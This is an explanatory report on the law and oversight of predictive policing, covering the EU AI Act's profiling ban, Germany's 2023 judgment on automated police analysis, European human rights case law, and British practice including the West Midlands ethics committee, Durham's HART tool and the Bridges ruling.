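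A regulator would need to test the model to check this, because a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one changes the result. Chicago's formula counted arrests and shootings, yet age seems to have mattered far more.

Under the exception, the human assessment must be "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". "Already" suggests that police must have facts about a crime before they use software to help assess them. The Los Angeles bulletins that told officers to "develop reasonable suspicion" reversed that order, since officers started with a name and then looked for facts.

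One of the Commission's examples fits this reading badly, because the software's assessment comes before the human one. The Commission would allow a system that picks out dangerous-looking behaviour in a crowd, as long as a person reviews the result before anyone acts. The better explanation for allowing it is that the system responds to behaviour it observes, while the ban targets predictions based on personal characteristics.

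### Four examples

A burglary forecast that rates areas by past crime, so that police can patrol the riskiest ones, is legal because it assesses no particular person. It probably also avoids the act's stricter rules for "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives burglary forecasts and criminality scores for whole neighbourhoods as examples of tools that are not high-risk, provided they do not profile individuals.

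PredPol would therefore have faced few duties under the act, despite the reporting errors in the Bogotá simulation and the feedback loops in the Oakland one. An amendment from July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to look for bias in such tools. It lets vendors and users process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as they do in a feedback loop. But the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias, so a police force can lawfully use a burglary map without ever checking who lives in the areas it marks.

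The ban applies most clearly to scores based only on personal traits, such as the guidelines' example of a police system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The guidelines also describe a tax authority that picks out suspected criminals using dual nationality, number of children and variables nobody can verify.

A third example resembles programmes that American police have run. In it, a police department scores children partly on the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents, then registers the children, monitors them and refers them to youth services. The Commission thinks this is probably illegal. The same reasoning would probably rule out Pasco County's use of school grades and childhood trauma, and the first version of Chicago's list, which scored people by their links to homicide victims.

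A risk score can be legal when it is combined with evidence. If police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery and have evidence that they joined online chats to buy weapons, they may use a system that combines forecasts for the area with number plate scans of the suspects' vehicles, because the suspicion existed before they used the software. The Commission would also allow a judge at a bail hearing to consult a risk score, even one based on income, age group and employment, because the accused already faces a specific charge. It is still uncomfortable that someone's income could raise the score.

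It is less clear whether the ban would cover the later versions of Chicago's list, which relied mostly on a person's own record. The police could argue that arrests are objective, verifiable facts about crime. But a drug arrest in 2014 is not evidence of involvement in a shooting in 2016, and nobody was investigating most of the people with scores. The act's list of high-risk uses mentions assessments of "past criminal behaviour", so its drafters expected some scores based on criminal records to be legal. A court could reasonably allow such scores for people on probation but forbid them for everyone arrested in a city.

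According to the European Commission, a system counts as person-based if it uses a location's risk score to profile someone who lives there. It is legal to give a street a high risk score, but illegal to predict that a man will offend based only on the fact that he lives there.

A prediction box that contains only one farmhouse is a harder case. The map seems to fall outside the ban if the software never connects the address to a name, but officers may know who lives there. The 2026 draft is more helpful because it exempts forecasts only if they are not linked to "identifiable individuals", and the residents of a single house are easy to identify. A force could avoid the problem by setting a minimum number of households per box and forbidding officers to treat a box as information about its residents.

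### Duties on tools that remain legal

A person-based tool that avoids the ban normally counts as high-risk if police use it. The act lets some listed tools out of this category if they do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as checking that a form is complete, but never if they profile people. The main duties are as follows:

- *Data quality.* The vendor has to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination.
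- *Records.* The system must log its operation automatically, and the police must normally keep the logs for at least six months.
- *Human oversight.* The police must assign people with the competence, training and authority to question the output or stop using the system. The guidelines add that these people need to understand automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily.
- *Impact assessment.* Before first use, the police must describe how they will use the system, how often, who could be affected, what harm could follow, and what they will do if it does.
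- *Registration.* The vendor and the police must enter the system in an EU database.

These duties address several failures in Chicago and Los Angeles, such as unmonitored searches, poor training and missing records. But six months of logs is short compared with the years of activity the Los Angeles inspector general reviewed, and a force that deleted older logs would leave an outside auditor with little to examine. The data duty is also limited, because a vendor can check records for internal errors and still not know about crimes that victims never reported.

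Registration gives the public the least information. Entries for police uses go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entries also omit information that other users of high-risk AI must supply, including the description of the system's data and logic and the summary of the impact assessment. Police have a fair reason to hide details that would help suspects avoid detection, but that reason does not apply to a tool's existence, its purpose or the crimes it covers. New York's police have to publish this information for their surveillance technologies.

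### What applies in December 2026

The EU planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 but postponed them that July. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which tell vendors how to comply in practice. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026.

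| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting individual crime from profiling alone | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Penalties for breaking the ban | In force since 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to support staff knowledge of AI | In force since 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Data quality, records, human oversight and impact assessment for police tools | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
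| The same duties for unchanged tools already in use by public authorities | Due by 2 August 2030, as in the original 2024 act |

The registration requirement is in a different part of the act from the duties that the EU postponed, so it still formally applies from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Police therefore probably have nothing to register until then.

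Under the European Union's amendment, a product qualifies for the 2030 deadline based on when its first unit went on sale or into use. A police force could buy a scoring tool in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, if the vendor had sold the same design to someone else before December 2027. A significant change to the design would end the delay, which is sensible but also gives vendors a reason not to improve an old model.

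Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face no financial penalty.

The EU's 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement already requires police to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It also forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. For the next year, scoring systems that the AI Act does not ban are therefore subject mainly to data protection law, and the Act adds little beyond the ban.

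### The argument over a full ban

In 2022 Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, and dozens of other organisations asked the EU to ban all predictive policing, whether it targets places or people. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban nearly as broad, which would also have covered predictions based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. The national governments' draft had contained no such ban, and the final text, with the word "solely", was a compromise.

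Supporters of a full ban can cite the act's own Recital 42, which states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", in line with the presumption of innocence. If it is wrong to suspect a man because of his debts and his address, adding one verified fact does not make them any more relevant. A full ban would also be much easier to enforce, because nobody would have to decide whether the extra evidence was substantial. Under the present rule, police forces and vendors mostly make that decision, and the public cannot see the register.

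The evidence about bias also supports the campaigners. The European Commission accepts that predictions from historical data may reinforce bias and overlook a person's circumstances. It treats these as risks to manage, whereas campaigners think the records are too distorted for those risks to be managed.

Governments reply that police have more information than officers can read and need help with it, and the Commission agrees that prediction can make forces with scarce resources more efficient. In January 2026 Ireland spoke for a group of countries that were worried even about the duties for high-risk systems, which would affect established police systems far less than a full ban. According to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), these countries feared that "disproportionate or overly broad compliance requirements" would make those systems ineffective.

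EU law also requires some predictions, such as an assessment of how likely people accused or convicted of sexual offences against children are to reoffend. A tested tool may make that assessment better than an official relying on intuition.

The efficiency argument is weaker than governments suggest. No trial that compared forecasts with ordinary crime analysis showed that the software reduced crime more, and RAND found no sign that Chicago's list protected the people on it. The reoffending example is a good reason not to ban every prediction, but it concerns people already before a court or under supervision, so it does little to justify scoring people who are merely in police files. A ban on using such scores to choose whom to visit or stop would cover the worst documented harms without affecting probation tools. For burglary maps, the more obvious gap is that no one is required to check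 the data or keep patrol records.

### Germany's judgment on automated police analysis

Germany's highest court has also limited police data analysis, but under the constitution, and its limits apply whether or not a system counts as AI. In February 2023 it struck down provisions in the police laws of the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse used a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to connect and search previously separate databases. Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) names Palantir as the supplier. Hamburg had passed almost the same provision but had not yet used it.

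The German Society for Civil Rights, which brought the case, argued that the software could create errors and lead to discrimination by police, according to International IDEA's *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023).

The right at stake was informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of information about them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that automated analysis interferes with this right in two ways. It can use data for a purpose other than the one police collected them for. It can also produce knowledge about a person that was in none of the original files, and may come close to a full profile. American courts, by contrast, have usually judged each record separately.

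The court did not forbid such analysis. It set conditions that become stricter as the analysis becomes more intrusive:

| What the analysis can do | What it may protect | What police need first |
|---|---|---|
| Build far-reaching profiles from broad data | Life, limb, liberty or something of similar weight | An identifiable danger |
| Intrude less severely, because the law limits the data and methods | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger, or less if the interest is especially weighty |
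| Find only what officers could find by hand more slowly, or only dangerous places | The purposes for which police may already use the data | No separate threshold of danger |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts pointing to a particular threat, though the harm doesn't have to be imminent. A general expectation that somebody with a certain profile will offend is not enough. In the bottom row, place-based tools receive lighter treatment, as they do under the AI Act, provided they generate no personal information.

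The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they put almost no limit on the data or the methods. Police could include data about witnesses and other people with no connection to a crime. The laws also allowed self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person was. The states pointed out that software for such unlimited analysis did not yet exist, but the court judged the laws by what they permitted. This approach is useful for police technology because a vendor can add a forecasting feature long after lawmakers have approved the product.

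Hesse's police told the court that in practice they used the platform only when they suspected that a serious crime had already happened and expected similar ones to follow. The court did not think this was enough, because a past crime does not by itself establish an identifiable danger.

The court declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under temporary restrictions. Police in Hesse had to have specific facts to support a suspicion of a particularly serious offence, expect similar offences that would threaten life, limb or the security of the state, and explain in writing why the data were suitable. They could not include information from phone taps, informants or the surveillance of homes.

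The Federal Constitutional Court requires the legislature itself to set the basic limits on data and methods in any future law. Police authorities can fill in the details if they document them reliably and publish them. This is more transparent than the AI Act's closed register, because people can read the rules for an analysis even though they cannot see the results.

Governments took the judgment as both a permission and a restriction. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would use it to draft a legal basis for a new police analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

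### The European test of necessity

The European Convention on Human Rights applies more widely than EU law, in 46 countries including Britain. Article 8 protects private life, and keeping a file on a person can interfere with it even if no officer ever knocks on the door. A government may interfere only if it meets three conditions:

1. The interference has a basis in law, and the law is clear enough to protect people against arbitrary use.
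2. It has a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
3. It is "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to the aim.

Evidence that a tool works is relevant to the third condition. If a list of high-risk people prevents no shootings, the police have no benefit to weigh against the intrusion. Even if it prevents some, they still have to consider whether a less intrusive method would have prevented as many.

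The European Court of Human Rights examined this kind of evidence in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), about the storage of DNA from people arrested but not convicted. The government said that such profiles had produced matches with about 14,000 offences, including 114 murders. The court noted that the figures did not show how many matches led to convictions, or how many convictions depended on keeping those particular samples. It accepted that the database had helped to fight crime, but unanimously found indefinite, indiscriminate storage disproportionate, so a tool's effectiveness does not by itself make its use proportionate.

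In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar test to a system that screens air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. Human review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were of no interest. The court thought that this weakened the case for the system but did not defeat it, because officials had to check each match individually before acting. It required them to use objective criteria that would catch errors and prevent discrimination. A high error rate is easier to defend when a match leads to an official reading a file than when it leads to a roadside search.

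Germany's court asked for less proof of benefit. It accepted that automated analysis was suitable and necessary because the states explained that officers could not search such large and varied data quickly enough by hand. That explanation is plausible, but it concerns how police work, and the court's summary cites no measured fall in crime. A stricter judge could ask for a comparison between what police achieved with the software and what they would have achieved without it, which most programmes in this field lack. Pittsburgh's results would help a police force show that patrols worked, but not that it needed the software.

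A patrol map might not interfere with anyone's private life until officers start stopping people. In *Gillan and Quinton v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered a power that let police in designated areas search anyone for articles connected with terrorism, without reasonable suspicion. The court found the power too broad and too poorly safeguarded to be "in accordance with the law", so it did not decide whether the power was necessary. A law that let officers search anyone in an area the software flagged would face the same objection, however accurate the map.

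## England and Wales: ethics committees, the equality duty and published records

The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone does not apply in England and Wales, and Parliament has not passed a ban of its own. Police there must comply with human rights, data protection and equality law, none of which deals specifically with crime prediction. West Midlands Police also puts its models before an ethics committee. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022), written by the committee's chair, describes it as the first of its kind in British policing.

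### How the West Midlands committee works

West Midlands Police covers Birmingham and the surrounding towns and has its own Data Analytics Lab. Under the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police’s Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019), the ethics committee gives independent advice on the lab's work to the chief constable, who runs the force, and to the commissioner, the elected official who oversees it. The committee can advise them to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it, or it can ask for more information. The chief constable and the commissioner make the final decision and can go ahead with a model the committee has voted to reject.

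Committee members come from universities, industry, policing, and the public and voluntary sectors, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). They have met at least quarterly since 2019. Police staff present each project and answer questions.

The commissioner publishes the briefing notes, minutes and advice. The papers for meetings between December 2020 and February 2023 went online five weeks to four months after the meetings. New York's police publish policies for their surveillance technologies, but the West Midlands papers also show what police claimed about a model before using it and which questions they failed to answer.

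### A model to predict first offences with a knife or gun

The committee's hardest case came from the National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS), a project that West Midlands Police led for seven other forces and the National Crime Agency, with Home Office money. In November 2019 its team proposed a model to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a knife or gun in the next 24 months. It would score everyone known to the police in the participating forces. According to West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), it used three kinds of information:

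- *past behaviour*, such as how many offences a person had committed, how often they had been a victim and how often intelligence reports mentioned them
- *free text*, which software searched for language related to guns and knives
- *networks*, meaning how closely a person was linked to people charged with serious violence

The team left out ethnicity, gender and location, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or poverty. But it kept intelligence reports, which partly reflect whom officers choose to watch.

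The team trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. It reported a precision of 54% for the West Midlands and 74% for West Yorkshire. Precision is the share of flagged people who went on to commit the offence, so 46 of every 100 people flagged in the West Midlands did not. The team thought that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights" and would at worst misdirect resources. This is hard to accept because the list was meant to guide interventions with named people. The team also argued that the model would have little effect on privacy because police already held the data, but combining records can reveal new information about people.

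Those precision figures were wrong. By March 2020 the team had found coding errors that made the model unviable. In August 2020, WIRED reported that the team had defined its training data incorrectly and that the actual precision was 14–19% for the West Midlands and 9–18% for West Yorkshire. At those rates, more than four in five people on the list would not have committed the predicted offence.

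The team found the error itself. Committee members, who read briefing notes, could not have found it without the code and data, but they helped by questioning the team's next step. In the exchange published in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), they asked why the team was already looking for another use for the model before working out why this use had failed. They suggested that police data might not contain the information needed to predict violence.

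The same exchange shows why the committee wanted results in plain numbers. Police reported that another NDAS model, for finding cases of modern slavery, had a recall of 60.6%, meaning it found 60.6% of the true cases. They then said it missed 17.02% of cases. If the first figure is right, the model missed 39.4% of the true cases, so the second figure must measure something else. The committee asked the team to state instead how many people a model would flag in a population of a given size, how many of those it would flag wrongly, and how many it would miss.

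### The vote to reject

The team returned on 1 July 2020 with a different plan. The model would pick out the 100 people at highest risk, or help police prioritise people they had already selected. Officers would need their own justification before acting. Nick Dale, the superintendent presenting the project, said early results suggested the model was more precise than the force's existing method when it focused on people under 25.

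One committee member said the accuracy of individual predictions was "clearly very low", and another felt that the project was going ahead regardless of their concerns. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2020), members voted unanimously to advise rejecting it. They said the team had not shown how the model improved on existing decisions or why its accuracy was good enough, or explained how police would protect young people from harmful or discriminatory interventions. The committee had raised these concerns more than once.

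Members did not oppose all predictive models. At the same meeting they asked for more information about one that forecast knife crime over four weeks in areas of more than a square kilometre. They wanted to know how the lab checked for bias, and one asked whether police would use the forecasts to justify searches without suspicion under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, now lists a West Midlands knife crime model that helps officers decide where to patrol.

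The lab also reported abandoning a third model, meant to predict violence from reports of community tension, because it found no usable link between the two. A department that has to explain its models in public has a good reason to drop the ones that don't work, though the lab might have dropped this one anyway.

### What advice can and cannot prevent

The committee's advice can change a project that the police still want to improve. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives the example of a chatbot for non-emergency calls. After members objected, the force told callers they were not talking to a person and let them switch to one. The panel, as the committee is now called, also sent back a model that estimated whether people involved in past stalking cases would commit or suffer serious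 crime. Members worried about false results and thought the model might amount to predictive policing.

Advice is much weaker against a project with determined backers. In 2021 the NDAS team returned with a violent crime dashboard. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Minutes and Advice* (2022) for that November record the presenter admitting that police never updated the reliability grades on the intelligence the dashboard used. In 2023 a chief superintendent asked the lab to identify the events that "cause an individual to be involved in serious violence", according to West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023). The committee could not stop the force from asking much the same question again, although these were different projects and a review process should allow revised proposals.

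The committee also had little time for each project. Its July 2020 meeting was scheduled for two and a half hours and covered eight models, which left less than 19 minutes per model. Members asked the force to bring fewer projects and to evaluate them properly before starting similar ones. They also wanted legal advice and a data protection assessment with every proposal. In March 2024 the chair was still asking whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024)).

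Reviewing a tool before launch reveals little about how staff will use it afterwards. The JC quotes minutes in which an assistant chief constable said the force had a policy on permitted uses of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A later report by the force, used in the decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match in Birmingham, cited a football match that had never taken place. Senior officers at first denied that AI was to blame, but in January 2026 the chief constable told MPs that the false result had come from Copilot. A similar gap between policy and practice could arise with risk scores, although Copilot itself does not forecast crime.

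The committee's independence also has limits. The commissioner's chief executive joined the committee in 2024–25, although the annual report says new terms of reference made it more independent. Most of the evidence about the committee's influence comes from people close to it. Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people for their 2024 study, which Oswald led while chairing the committee.

An advisory committee can therefore expose weak proposals and embarrass a force that ignores its advice. To prevent harm reliably, it would need the power to block a model until the force answered its questions, independent testers with access to the code and data, and regular reports on how officers used the results.

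### Durham's custody tool

Police in Durham, in north-east England, used a person-based model called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). It rated the risk that people in custody would reoffend as high, moderate or low, as Big Brother Watch's *Written evidence (NTL0037)* to Parliament explains. Custody officers used the rating to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution. The programme was for people at moderate risk, so someone wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance to avoid a criminal record.

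Most of HART's 34 predictors were about a person's criminal history, but two were based on home postcodes. Its developers acknowledged that using postcodes could create a feedback loop if police responded by concentrating on high-risk areas. The force had also used Mosaic, a marketing database that sorted households by postcode into groups with names such as "Asian Heritage". An address is a poor reason to deny someone an alternative to prosecution, even though it may help predict reoffending, because that means judging them partly by their neighbours.

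Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force said this was because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and meet legal and ethical requirements, and did not say that the tool was biased. Other forces should plan for this work, because a model that nobody maintains can become misleading, as Chicago's did.

### The equality duty and the *Bridges* judgment

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty governs how a force reaches a decision, so a force that finds a racial disparity does not automatically have to abandon the tool. Other parts of the act forbid discrimination itself.

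The leading case on the duty and police technology is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in public places with a list of wanted people. The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had acted unlawfully in three respects:

1. Its rules left too much to individual officers, who could decide whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras.
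2. Its data protection impact assessment did not deal properly with the effect on people's privacy rights.
3. It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this might be understandable, but it did not excuse the force, which could not pass its legal duty to anyone else. They ruled that the force had broken the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was.

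The same reasoning should apply to a forecast. Before using a risk score, a force would need to check whether the score is wrong more often for some groups than for others, and keep checking once officers use it. For a patrol map, it would need to know who lives in the marked areas and whom officers stop there. Leaving ethnicity out of the model, as the NDAS team did, does not satisfy the duty, and a force cannot rely on a vendor's assurance or an ethics committee's approval.

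The NDAS team planned to compare the people its model flagged with the general population. That would reveal a disparity, but the team would have to compare error rates between groups to find out whether the model made more mistakes about one of them.

*Bridges* is a weaker safeguard against hidden tools. South Wales Police used its cameras openly, but people usually won't know when their names move up a risk list.

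### A national register with few police records

The government runs a public register of algorithmic tools used by public bodies. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public body describes what a tool does, why it uses the tool, what data go in, how staff use the output and what risks it has identified. Central government departments must publish records for tools that significantly affect decisions or deal directly with the public, with some exemptions. Police forces do not have to publish records but may do so voluntarily.

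Few police forces have published records of the algorithms they use. Hampshire and Thames Valley police were an early exception, publishing a joint record on a model that assesses the risk of domestic abuse. In 2022 a House of Lords committee recommended a compulsory register of algorithms used in policing and criminal justice, but the government rejected the idea.

West Midlands Police discloses far more than most forces, though it does so without using the register. In reply to an information request in December 2025, it said it was using four machine learning models and referred the requester to the ethics panel's published papers. A resident has to read years of minutes to work out which proposals became working tools, but could find out in a few minutes if each tool had a register entry.

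Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database in 2016. It grew to hold records on nearly half a million people, including police intelligence, mental health problems and teenage pregnancies. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that few of those people knew about the database for many years.

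### Amnesty's call for a ban

*Automated Racism*, a 120-page report published in February 2025 by the campaign group Amnesty International UK, gives the fullest count of forecasting by British police, finding it in at least 33 forces. Amnesty sent freedom of information requests to police forces, searched public sources, and interviewed academics, community organisers and people in the affected areas.

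The count covers a wide range of tools and includes forces that "have used" them in the past. Kent Police, for example, used PredPol from 2013 to 2018 but dropped it after finding it "challenging" to show whether the software had reduced crime. The total therefore does not show how many forces were using forecasting software in 2025, or how many of their systems did more than an ordinary hot spot map.

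When it announced the findings, Amnesty International UK accused forces of trying to predict crime "by racially profiling communities". Its evidence for the number of forces involved is stronger than its evidence for racial profiling, because a burglary map can have a disparate impact without anyone choosing neighbourhoods because of race. The criticism is more convincing for lists of people, such as the gang profiling in Greater Manchester. Prolific North quotes Amnesty's finding that those profiles "can be based on no evidence of offending".

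Amnesty concluded that these systems breach Britain's human rights obligations and called for a ban on both place-based and person-based crime prediction. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which represents senior officers, replied that forces have limited resources and that the public would expect them to concentrate on areas with the most reported crime. It also said that hot spot patrols deter crime effectively. The field trials support that claim, but it does not justify scoring individuals. The council's reliance on reported crime also leaves out victims who never call the police.

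### British policy in 2026

The UK government wants much more crime forecasting. Through its Concentrations of Crime Data Challenge, it is paying university and business teams to develop a crime map that should cover England and Wales by 2030. It committed an initial £4 million and asked for prototypes by April 2026. The map is meant to help halve knife crime and violence against women and girls within a decade.

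The map would be place-based, but ministers said in 2025 that its developers would explore combining police, council and social services data, including data on the behaviour of known offenders. If the finished system uses such data, a small marked area could point to a particular household, so the developers would need to keep personal records out of the map patrol officers see.

A separate national centre, Police.AI, is meant to help forces adopt AI and save officers' time. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports that automating paperwork and speeding up investigations could free the equivalent of 3,000 officers. Most of this work does not involve prediction, but the centre could also test forecasting tools once for all forces. That would suit small forces that cannot afford the upkeep that proved too much for Durham. RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from a defence and security think tank,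 recommends redesigning how police record crime so that models do not learn from selective or incomplete data.

Documents that the campaign group Statewatch obtained in 2025 showed that the Ministry of Justice was also studying whether official data could better identify people at risk of killing someone. The ministry had originally called this work the Homicide Prediction Project. The data-sharing agreement covered information on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability. Statewatch believed that the project also used data on people with no convictions. The ministry denied this and said that the work was for research only.

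Such research can be worthwhile, since probation officers already have to judge which offenders are dangerous. But England and Wales have only about 500 homicides a year, so even a good model would mostly flag people who will never kill anyone. A published test on old records would show how many people it wrongly flags, before anyone considered using the scores.

In June 2025 the Green MP Siân Berry proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have banned certain forms of predictive policing, but the House of Commons did not add it to the bill.

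National oversight has developed more slowly than the technology. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Data Ethics Committee minutes and advice 08.02.23* (2023) record a committee member saying in February 2023 that the Home Office had shown little enthusiasm for a national version of the committee. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, has since worked on what such a body would need. The future of the West Midlands model is uncertain because the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

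The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (July 2026) reviews 62 British papers containing 1,114 statistical analyses and identifies 49 factors associated with crime or other incidents. Deprivation and income inequality, for example, were associated with more burglary, robbery and theft.

The review is a weaker basis for forecasting than those totals suggest. It rated the evidence for a factor as "good" if at least seven analyses had tested it, which measures how much research there was, not how strong or consistent the results were. The papers contained an average of 18 analyses each, so seven could come from a single paper. Eighteen of the 49 factors had only one or two analyses. The reviewers looked mainly for studies from 2011 to 2021. They state that the associations do not establish causes.

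Such associations may help the Home Office estimate how many officers a region needs. They don't show that a model could pick the right street for tonight's patrol, let alone that a person from a deprived area is likely to commit a burglary.

In November 2026 Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. It will examine whether new tools deliver their intended benefits and consider the government's plan for a new National Police Service to buy technology for all forces (Home Affairs Committee, *New inquiry*, 2026). Central buying would give the government a simple way to improve disclosure, since it could refuse to buy any forecasting tool without an independent bias test and a public register entry.
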